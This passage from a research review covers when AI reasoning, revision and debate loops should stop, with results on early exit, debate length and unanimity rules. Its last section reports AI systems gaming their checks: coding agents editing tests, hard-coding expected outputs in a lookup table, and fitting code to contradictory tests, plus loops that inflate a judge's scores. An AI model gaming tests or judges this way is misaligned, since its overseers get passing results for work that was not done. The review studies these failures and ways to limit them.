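| gpt-oss-20b, programming | 38.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
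| gpt-oss-20b, factual accuracy | 53.6% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics and science | 46.9% | 68.6% | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, programming | 25.4% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, factual accuracy | 52.4% | 46.5% | 56.9% | 68.3% |

Across all five models, DEER was 1.7 to 11.6 points less accurate than full reasoning on mathematics and science. Nguyen and colleagues use a score that reaches 1 only if a method matches both the accuracy and the token use of the best budget chosen in hindsight. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, DEER scored 0.381, while Statistical Early Exit, which kept the full 82.4% accuracy but saved few tokens, scored 0.191. On programming, DEER scored only 0.074, and none of the ten methods was best in every case.

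As with CommonSenseQA, lucky guesses inflate the hindsight column, especially for factual accuracy, where one of the two tests has yes-or-no questions.

For most methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. But waiting longer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When one method had stopped gpt-oss-20b at a right answer, stopping later in the same chain gave a wrong answer 0.8% of the time on AIME problems and 13.3% of the time on GPQA. To check that this was more than chance, Nguyen and colleagues had the models answer eight times from each of several random points in a chain. Accuracy rose with more reasoning on average, but the drops within individual chains were larger than chance would explain.

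A forced stop does not always end the reasoning. After early exits, Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning in its final answer nearly half the time, judging by leftover reasoning markers and words such as "wait" and "actually", while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a judge also scored the reasoning behind DEER's right answers 10 to 27 points lower on a 100-point scale than that behind right answers from full reasoning chains.

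Some early-exit methods use convergence of the answer instead of the model's confidence to decide when to stop. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that its early-stopping methods, one of which waits for consistent answers, matched or beat full reasoning on simple factual questions. They were less stable on MATH-500 and GPQA, which take more reasoning. *Settle* (2026) finds where the answer became stable in finished reasoning chains and trains the model to end its reasoning there. In one of its examples, the answer went from 107 to 106 and back to 107, so stopping at the wrong moment would have given 106. The training labels depend only on the model's own answers, so the model also learns to stop at stable wrong answers.

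### When the model says it has finished

A model can also say that its work is complete, as agents often do at the end of a task. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how good this judgment is on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics. At each turn, the model decided whether to stop or refine its answer again, up to five turns.

Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no questions about the answer. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most of the others, language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. GPT-4.1 then graded the reference answers against the checklists, and the researchers removed the 1.1% of items that those answers failed. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

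Most models stopped after three or four turns on average. When the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped, it had met every item on the checklist for only 31.3% of the problems, up from 29.5% with its first answers. This standard is strict, because a model that met each of ten items 90% of the time, independently, would complete only 35% of the checklists. Still, the models stopped with at least one requirement unmet on more than two-thirds of the problems.

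Many of the 34 models gained nothing from revising. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, and it used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. On one probability problem, it first explored several approaches. By the third turn, it was mainly confirming that its earlier solution was consistent, and it concluded that no substantive changes were needed.

Models that revised for more turns tended to have lower scores. The extra turns may not have caused this, because the open-weight reasoning models stopped later than the proprietary ones and also started from lower scores.

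To find out why revision achieved so little, Lee and colleagues gave two models more information. In one version, they showed the model the whole checklist but not its results. In another, they told it after each turn which items its answer had failed.

| Checklists fully met | First answer | Turn 5, no help | Turn 5, whole checklist shown | Turn 5, failed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
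| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Both models could make many of the necessary changes when given the checklist of what a complete answer required. Without it, they could identify little of what was missing, so they had little basis for deciding that they had finished. When the researchers disclosed only half of the items, models fixed the failures those items covered but still struggled with the rest.

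The gains from feedback are partly a product of how the test was designed. Most of the checklist items come from reference answers, so a list of failed items can reveal part of the solution, and it also shows the model which parts to leave alone. Not every model made full use of the feedback. With the failed items listed, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 98.4% of the checklists by the fifth turn, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5 and 30.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same limit, in which models kept wrong answers even after targeted criticism written with access to the correct ones.

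## Experiments on the length of AI debates

When several models work on one question, a loop can stop when they agree. This rule suits debates meant to improve an answer, in which the models read one another's answers and revise their own. In a debate meant for oversight, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, so they are not expected to agree, and the debate usually ends after a fixed number of turns.

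*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found three common ways of settling debates meant to improve answers: a majority vote, a judge's decision, and consensus, where no model disagrees. Almost all the systems in the review also limit the number of rounds.

### Debate compared with a vote

Three models that debate for two rounds write nine answers, three at the start and three in each round. Huang and colleagues tested whether a simple vote among nine answers would work better than debate. They ran Du and colleagues' debate procedure with three copies of GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, but on the full GSM8K test set instead of 100 questions. For comparison, they had the model answer each question several times independently and took the most common answer.

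| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so a vote among three answers already gave most of the improvement from debate. The second round of debate lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while adding three more independent answers to the vote raised its accuracy by 2.9 points.

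That experiment used one model from 2023 and one set of questions. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made a similar comparison on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning. Five copies of a small model answered each question, debated for two, three or five rounds, and then voted. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

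| Model | One answer | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The vote without debate used five answers per question, against 15 for two rounds of debate and 30 for five.

Qwen's two-round debates scored below voting overall only because of the arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate averaged 73.4%, but debate fell to 71.1% after five rounds. For Llama, voting still beat two rounds of debate by 2.5 points when the arithmetic problems were excluded.

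### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which each debater holds a weight for every possible answer. Each round, a debater picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to its weights. It then adds one to an answer's weight for each debater, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of them will give the right answer and two the wrong one. The weights become 6 and 4, and the chance is still 60%. If four happen to be right, the weights become 7 and 3 and the chance rises to 70%. If only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the chance does not change:

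E[p_{t+1} | everything up to round t] = p_t

Here p_t is a debater's probability of giving the right answer after round t. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale.

The theorem applies to the average debater's accuracy, not to the accuracy of the group's majority vote. If five debaters answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, because their errors partly cancel out. Once they have read one another's answers, their errors are no longer independent. If they all agree after a set number of rounds, the group is right only as often as a single debater, 60% of the time. Debate can therefore make the vote less accurate without making the average debater less accurate, which would explain the decline between two and five rounds. Choi and colleagues also measured the average accuracy of the individual debaters, which stayed roughly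 flat across rounds.

The proof covers identical debaters that all see one another. It can fail if three debaters form a line, where the two at the ends cannot see each other, because their beliefs diverge. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the pooled belief of debaters that differ, if they all see one another and all the debaters' weights have the same total.

A more important assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This makes right and wrong answers equally persuasive, which excludes the main rationale for debate, that a sound argument should persuade more models than a faulty one.

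Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that debaters can interpret a question in several ways, and that the correct interpretation fits the question best and is the most likely to produce the right answer. Each debater reads all the responses and updates its belief in each interpretation by Bayes' rule. They prove that debate beats a vote on the opening answers as long as at least one opening response fits the correct interpretation better than it fits any other.

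This last condition excludes questions that every model misunderstands from the start. The proof also assumes that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when models copy one another or share strong biases.

Which theorem is the better guide depends on whether correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues estimated how much such an advantage could raise accuracy by using the answer key to freeze a debater's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% in an ordinary debate. They then tried two rules that need no answer key. Under the first, a debater kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the second, a debater had a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Accuracy after five rounds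 was 75.2% with the first rule and 75.8% with the second, both below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

Debate may improve accuracy more when the debaters differ. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and debate scored about 84% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. *From Debate to Decision* used three models from different developers. A vote after debate was more accurate than a vote on their first answers, but accuracy levelled off after one round of exchange.

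### Accuracy round by round

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) used a pilot study to choose the length of its debates. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn, each reading everything said earlier. They debated 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Averaged over ten pairings of models, most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds, and the rate of unanimous agreement also levelled off by the fourth. The models gave their first answers in round one, so four rounds allowed three revisions.

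Part of the improvement may come from weaker models adopting the stronger one's answers, so debates among equals might level off sooner. Speaking order still mattered after four rounds. In the main experiment, teams scored 1.1 to 4.7 points higher, depending on the question set, when the stronger model spoke first instead of last.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from more than one round of debate. Two small models read about 2,600 short stories, each with the relevant social norm in the prompt, and decided whether the behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. If they still disagreed after debating, a larger version of Gemma 2 decided.

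| Accuracy | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |

One round scored highest, but a lead of 0.2 points on this many stories could easily be chance, so the sounder conclusion is that four more rounds added nothing. Ki and colleagues attribute Llama's lower accuracy in longer debates mainly to cases where it got stuck and the discussion stalled. The larger Gemma model scored 79.2% on its own, so its decisions may also have hidden changes in the debaters' accuracy.

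The same two small models did improve when they repeatedly reflected on their own answers. Llama rose from 65.7% after one reflection to 68.9% after three, and Gemma from 72.5% to 74.6%. The prompt gave them a rule to check each story against, which may have made their errors easier to find. Both still scored well below the final decisions from debate.

Tillmann's review of work up to February 2025 supports the general pattern that most gains come early, but the best number of rounds varied between studies. Accuracy peaked at two rounds in some studies and levelled off at three, four or five in others. Harder tasks tended to benefit from more rounds. One software development system that divided the work into phases kept improving with further exchanges.

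The evidence that accuracy later declines is weaker. Many of the studies report no standard errors, and many stop at three or four rounds, so they cannot show what happens afterwards. Tillmann describes an experiment where accuracy fell slightly over several rounds, then jumped between the ninth and tenth. That jump could be noise, and so could some of the reported peaks.

### Stopping when everyone agrees

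A unanimity rule ends the debate after any round in which all the answers match, and the program returns the shared answer. If the answers never match, the debate continues until it reaches a limit, and the program then usually takes a majority vote. This saves rounds on easy questions, but it treats agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

*From Debate to Decision* measured how often that assumption fails. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answered 4,158 test questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, then debated for three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they unanimously chose a wrong answer after the debate. The rate was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Across all 4,158 questions, they finished with a unanimous wrong answer on 586 and a unanimous right one on 3,434.

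A vote on the first answers could have been wrong on many of the same questions, so debate may not have caused all 469 errors. But in each case the models disagreed before the debate and agreed by the end, which removed a warning sign that could have prompted someone to check the answer.

Xu and colleagues describe a debate in which a stronger model adopted the wrong answer of two weaker ones in its first turn. The models were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a gear or pulley to a shaft. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two copies of the weaker Flash-Lite, which had both chosen the thickness of the key, and it chose the same. All three kept that answer to the end, so a unanimity rule would have stopped the debate after one round with the wrong answer.

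The researchers then repeated the debate with an instruction that made Gemini 2.5 Flash less agreeable. This time it defended the shaft diameter, and both weaker models switched to the right answer in the second round. So the models could agree unanimously on either answer, depending on how readily the strongest model gave way.

### Stopping when a debate stalls

Some debates never reach agreement, and a unanimity rule runs these to the limit. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, add a test for two patterns that suggest further rounds will not help. Their procedure starts with only two models, from different families:

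1. Both models answer independently. If their answers match, the program stops and returns the shared answer.
2. If not, each model reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The program stops if they now agree.
3. The program counts consecutive swaps, in which each model adopts the other's previous answer, and consecutive deadlocks, in which both keep their answers and still disagree.
4. If either count reaches two, or the debate reaches its round limit, the question goes to a larger group for a weighted vote. Otherwise the program returns to step 2.

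In the treasure-chest problem, one model might answer 560 and the other 595. If they swap answers and then swap back, the program counts two swaps and ends the debate. Each model has adopted the other's answer twice, and they still disagree. A deadlock, in which neither answer changes, would pass a simple convergence test, but the program treats it as a reason to seek more opinions.

Most members of the larger group read a summary of the debate before they vote. The rest answer from scratch, so that mistakes in the debate cannot influence them.

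HCP-MAD scored 54.0% on GPQA using Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B together. Ordinary debates among copies of one model scored 46.0% with Qwen and 49.5% with Llama. HCP-MAD also combines two model families and brings in extra voters, so the comparison does not show how much its stopping rule contributed.

The first step is the weakest, and most questions end there. Liu and colleagues report that more than 75% of the answers on which the two models agree are right. They consider this reliable enough to stop, but up to a quarter of those answers could be wrong, and no later step checks them.

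### Stopping when the votes are stable

Hu and colleagues use debate to improve the verdicts of several AI judges. Their stopping rule examines the pattern of verdicts across many questions, whereas Morandi's sequential test adds up evidence on one question at a time. After each round, the program does the following:

1. It counts how many judges are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to those counts that describes how accurate the judges are. The curve is a mixture of two distributions, so it can represent, for example, one attentive group and one careless group.
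3. It measures the largest gap between this round's cumulative curve and the previous round's, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. It ends the debate once the curves are similar enough.

Suppose the fitted curve puts 30% of judges below 50% accuracy after one round and 28% after the next. If the two cumulative curves never differ by more than these 2 percentage points, the statistic is 0.02.

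The rule detects when further debate no longer changes the overall results. The results may be stable because most judges are right, or because the same share of them is wrong every time. They can also look stable while individual judges change their minds. For example, if two judges keep swapping a right answer and a wrong one, the number of right answers stays at one.

The rule is also difficult to apply in practice, because Hu and colleagues define the count as the number of correct decisions, which can't be calculated for a new question whose answer is unknown. A developer could use labeled questions to find the round at which debates settle, then apply that limit to new questions. Hu and colleagues report that their debates were more accurate than majority voting across several benchmarks and that the rule kept computation down.

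### Stopping when one candidate is left

*From Debate to Decision* tests a rule that stops only when the models' stated probabilities leave a single plausible answer. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of candidate answers instead of just one. The program first calibrates the rule on questions with known answers:

1. After a given round, each model states a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
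2. For each calibration question, the program calculates a score, which is one minus the average probability of the right answer. A high score means the models gave the right answer little chance.
3. It sets a cutoff that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. With 100 calibration questions, the cutoff is the 96th-lowest score.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

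If one option remains, the program can stop and return it. If several remain, the debate continues. If several still remain after the last round, the program sends the question and those options to a person. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

The cutoff depends on how reliable the models' probabilities are in each subject. For first answers in mathematics it was 0.750, so an option needed an average probability of at least 25% to stay in the set. In engineering it was 0.975, so 2.5% was enough. If the models gave one option 80% and another 15%, the program would stop in mathematics but continue in engineering, where the models had more often given the right answer a low probability.

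This rule accepts far fewer answers than unanimity does. In law, it reached a single candidate on only 6.2% of questions. Of the answers it accepted before the last round, 90.0% were right, compared with 67.9% under the unanimity rule. In mathematics, it settled 98.2% of questions with almost the same accuracy as unanimity. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the rule declining to answer doubtful questions, not to better reasoning.

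They also applied the test to the final round of every debate. It would have sent an answer to a person whenever it left more than one candidate. That would have happened for 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers (about 480) and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones (about 1,095), so a reviewer would have checked more than two right answers for every wrong one. In mathematics, the test flagged only 11.4% of the unanimous wrong answers.

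A much simpler rule, which flagged any answer whose leading option had an average probability below 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds a list of plausible alternatives for the reviewer and a formal guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

At a round chosen in advance, the candidate set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. In the experiments, the measured rate ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%. The guarantee holds on average over questions drawn from the same source as the calibration questions, so it can fail for a particular subject among them or when the questions come from a different source.

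The 95% target also applies to sets of all sizes taken together, not to single-member sets alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer, which meets the target. If 500 of the sets have a single member and all 50 misses are among them, the single answers are right only 90% of the time.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the program stops at the first round that leaves one candidate, because checking after every round gives a wrong answer several chances to be the only one left. If the right answer can be missing up to 5% of the time at each of four checks, the chance that it is missing at least once could be as high as 20%. Lowering the limit to 1.25% per check would bring the total back to 5%, but the sets of candidates would be larger and more questions would have to go to a person.

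The results suggest that answers accepted later are less reliable. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, 91.0% of the answers that the rule accepted before any debate were correct, compared with 89.1%, 80.7% and 81.1% of those it first accepted after one, two and three rounds. Easy questions tend to settle first, so this decline does not show that debate made the later answers worse.

### Turn limits in debates before a judge

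These agreement rules don't suit a debate for oversight, because each side is supposed to keep defending its answer. The number of turns determines which objections and replies the judge hears before deciding. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, the better choice seemed to change with each reply. A fixed limit can cut off a decisive reply. Their rule of continuing until one side resigns is meant to prevent this.

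Instructions to debaters can reduce some problems with a fixed limit on rounds. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two models defend assigned positions on whether another model's response contains an error. The prompt tells them to omit any concluding summary because more rounds may follow, and warns of penalties for repetition. Debaters who do not know which turn is their last have less reason to save an argument for the end, when the other side could not answer it.

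The best length probably also depends on the judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns, and debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges. Since the length was fixed, the result does not show whether more turns would have helped the AI judges or only given them more material to misjudge. The levelling-off at three or four rounds in other debates is a poor guide to how many turns a judge needs, because it reflects models that have stopped changing their own answers.

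## Experiments on loops that satisfy the judge without doing the task

A loop that stops when a judge approves the answer or when the tests pass can game that condition, meaning it meets the condition without achieving what its designer wanted. Researchers often study gaming in training, where a model's weights change in response to a score, but it can also happen while the weights stay fixed.

### How a score rises without better work

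The simplest cause is selection. Each repeated check is another chance for the judge to accept a draft by mistake. Suppose every draft deserves 6 out of 10, and the judge's score is off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability. A loop that stops at a score of 8 will write five drafts on average and return one that still deserves 6, because it stops only when the judge scores a draft 2 points too high.

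*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without running them. It approved about 47% of single programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the loop could pick an approved program from all 16, the judge approved about 88% of the picks, but only 29% passed.

A loop that keeps a revision whenever it scores higher on a small test has the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) used such loops to revise a model's instructions for two classification tasks. With 16 test items, the loops reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on new items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and accuracy on new items rose by 4.3 and 1.8. Each figure is an average of only four runs,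 which is too few to establish how much the larger test helped.

When the judge also gives feedback, each round shows the generator what the judge rewards, and the next draft can supply more of it whether or not the work improves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised the prompt of a working system. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the loop wrapped every explanation in set phrases full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

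Selection and adaptation can both occur without any attempt to cheat. In deliberate exploitation, an agent takes a shortcut that its instructions rule out, such as editing a test it was told to leave alone. The remedy depends on the cause. A more accurate score reduces selection errors, while an instruction not to cheat can only affect behaviour that the model recognises as cheating.

### Essays revised for a judge

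Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with human ratings as a loop progressed. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge under different prompts:

1. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements.
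2. The author rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions.
3. The two steps repeated for five rounds, whatever the scores.

The researchers hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, to score the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators rated each version. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence, so they could not reward visible progress. The researchers also used an "offline" judge, which was the same model but was shown one version at a time and had no influence on the revisions.

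With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell for the last version. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators', so using a model as judge does not by itself explain the inflation.

The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds of the conversation. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

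The cause of the gap is uncertain. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, and that a shared history strengthens this effect. The judge might also reward the author for following its suggestions, but that would not explain why the gap disappeared when the judge saw more of the history than the author did.

GPT-4 showed a smaller effect. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose too. Two models are not enough to establish that larger models are less prone to the effect.

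For GPT-3.5, the annotators' and the judge's scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other three criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds. A loop that stopped only when this judge gave a high score could therefore have kept rewriting essays after people stopped seeing any benefit.

Human ratings of essays are noisy because people can reasonably disagree about depth and style, and each average for one combination of histories covers 23 essays with three ratings each. The large gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' scores is better supported than the finding that the last revision made the essays worse.

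These results favour a judge that does not see earlier rounds, at least for the decision to stop. Such a judge cannot check whether the author dealt with earlier comments, so a loop might need a second judge to give feedback. Pan and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their offline judge never decided when to stop, and choosing drafts by a judge's scores can inflate those scores too.

### Separate and stronger judges

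Using a different model as judge should help if the generator is exploiting weaknesses specific to one model. Zhou tested this by training Qwen3-4B to answer GSM8K questions in ways it would itself approve. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to other judges.

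| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all approve | 44% | 55% |

Training optimizes against a judge far more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, so these rates do not apply to an ordinary loop. But they add to the evidence that judges from different developers make the same mistakes. In the programming experiment, which involved no training, using a larger judge from the same family reduced the gap between approval and correctness from 59 points to 38 when the judge chose among 16 programs.

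Changing the order of the judge's work helped much more than changing the judge. When prompted to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer before comparing the two answers, it accepted 1.2%.

Having the judge write its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, it cut the larger judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but raised the smallest judge's from 59 to 64, because that judge's solutions were mostly wrong. It also takes extra computation, since the judge must solve each problem again, and it doesn't suit essays, which have no single correct answer.

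*AppliedScientist* (2026) concludes that a loop guided by an AI reviewer improved the 30 research papers it revised. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper, though choosing the best revisions inflates the second average. A separate AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also scored the revised papers higher. This result makes it less likely that the loop merely fit one reviewer's preferences, but two AI reviewers can share a preference that human experts do not.

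### Coding agents and held-out tests

A test suite covers only part of what a program should do. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code, for a program that reads a common data format, to 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers held out a second set that combined the features without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a held-out test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

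Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. Scores on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely, with stronger models generally doing better. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer loop selected which version to improve.

The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

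More steps did not close the gap, and in several settings the most severe cases got worse. The paper's appendix includes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents worked on speeding up code for graphics processors. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. A loop that stops when the visible tests pass would have stopped there, although nothing suggests the agent was trying to cheat.

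In the clearest exploit, an agent told to write a compiler instead stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer loop discarded it for the lookup table because it selected the version with the higher visible score.

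Ordinary incompleteness also contributes to the gap. Zhao and colleagues tested another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had developed against a different test suite under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had never used SpecBench's tests, so gaming them cannot explain the gap. The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

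Adding harder visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help an agent that is capable of the task but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

The earlier study also tried self-critique, in which the agent reviewed its own history for signs of gaming. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score reduced the share of graphics-processor tasks with a visible gain but no real one from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the same method raised the corresponding share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

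### Tests that no honest program can pass

Held-out tests cannot easily distinguish cheating from weak work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the specification. A "one-off" task has one wrong expected value, and a "conflicting" task has two tests that require different results from the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flaw, so any pass counts as cheating.

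GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of the shorter problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or returned different results for the same input.

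Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of just one, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating did not depend on the extra rounds. The pass rate on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version with newer models in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). In every pass, the model wrote code to fit the wrong test. All the passes were on one-off tasks, of which Sonnet passed 43%. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 2.9% because Ghosh's agents had more tools and fewer submissions.

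Repeated failure did not explain the cheating. In 16 of the 55 cases in Ghosh's main analysis, the agent wrote the special case into the first version of the program, before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs distinguished cheating runs from the others no better than chance. The agents could read the tests from the start, so a lower limit on rounds would probably have prevented few of these cases.

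Experiments that use impossible tasks have their own weaknesses. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files had other faults, such as failing to compile. An agent that sees an obvious contradiction may also decide the assignment is faulty and openly repair it, which is different from hiding a failure.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks that looked possible and planted forbidden help, such as a rival candidate's answers. Cheating scores, averaged over ten categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Most categories count any attempt to use the forbidden material, whether or not it leads to a passing answer. In one chess task, changing a single sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating.

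Both benchmarks are designed to tempt the model to cheat, so their rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers planted, which doesn't prove that it is honest. Cheating is harder to detect without planted opportunities. When *ProgramBench* (2026) used nine model judges to look for cheating in open-ended programming tasks, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models.

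### Restricting the tests and offering a way out

Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the unaltered tasks because agents lost useful information. Making the tests read-only restored that performance. Agents could no longer edit the tests but could still write code to fit them, so this worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing the tests.

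Instructions took less effort and were sometimes very effective. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. Ghosh added a single sentence to Sonnet 5.5's prompt and counted cheating on the same 60 one-off tasks.

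| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
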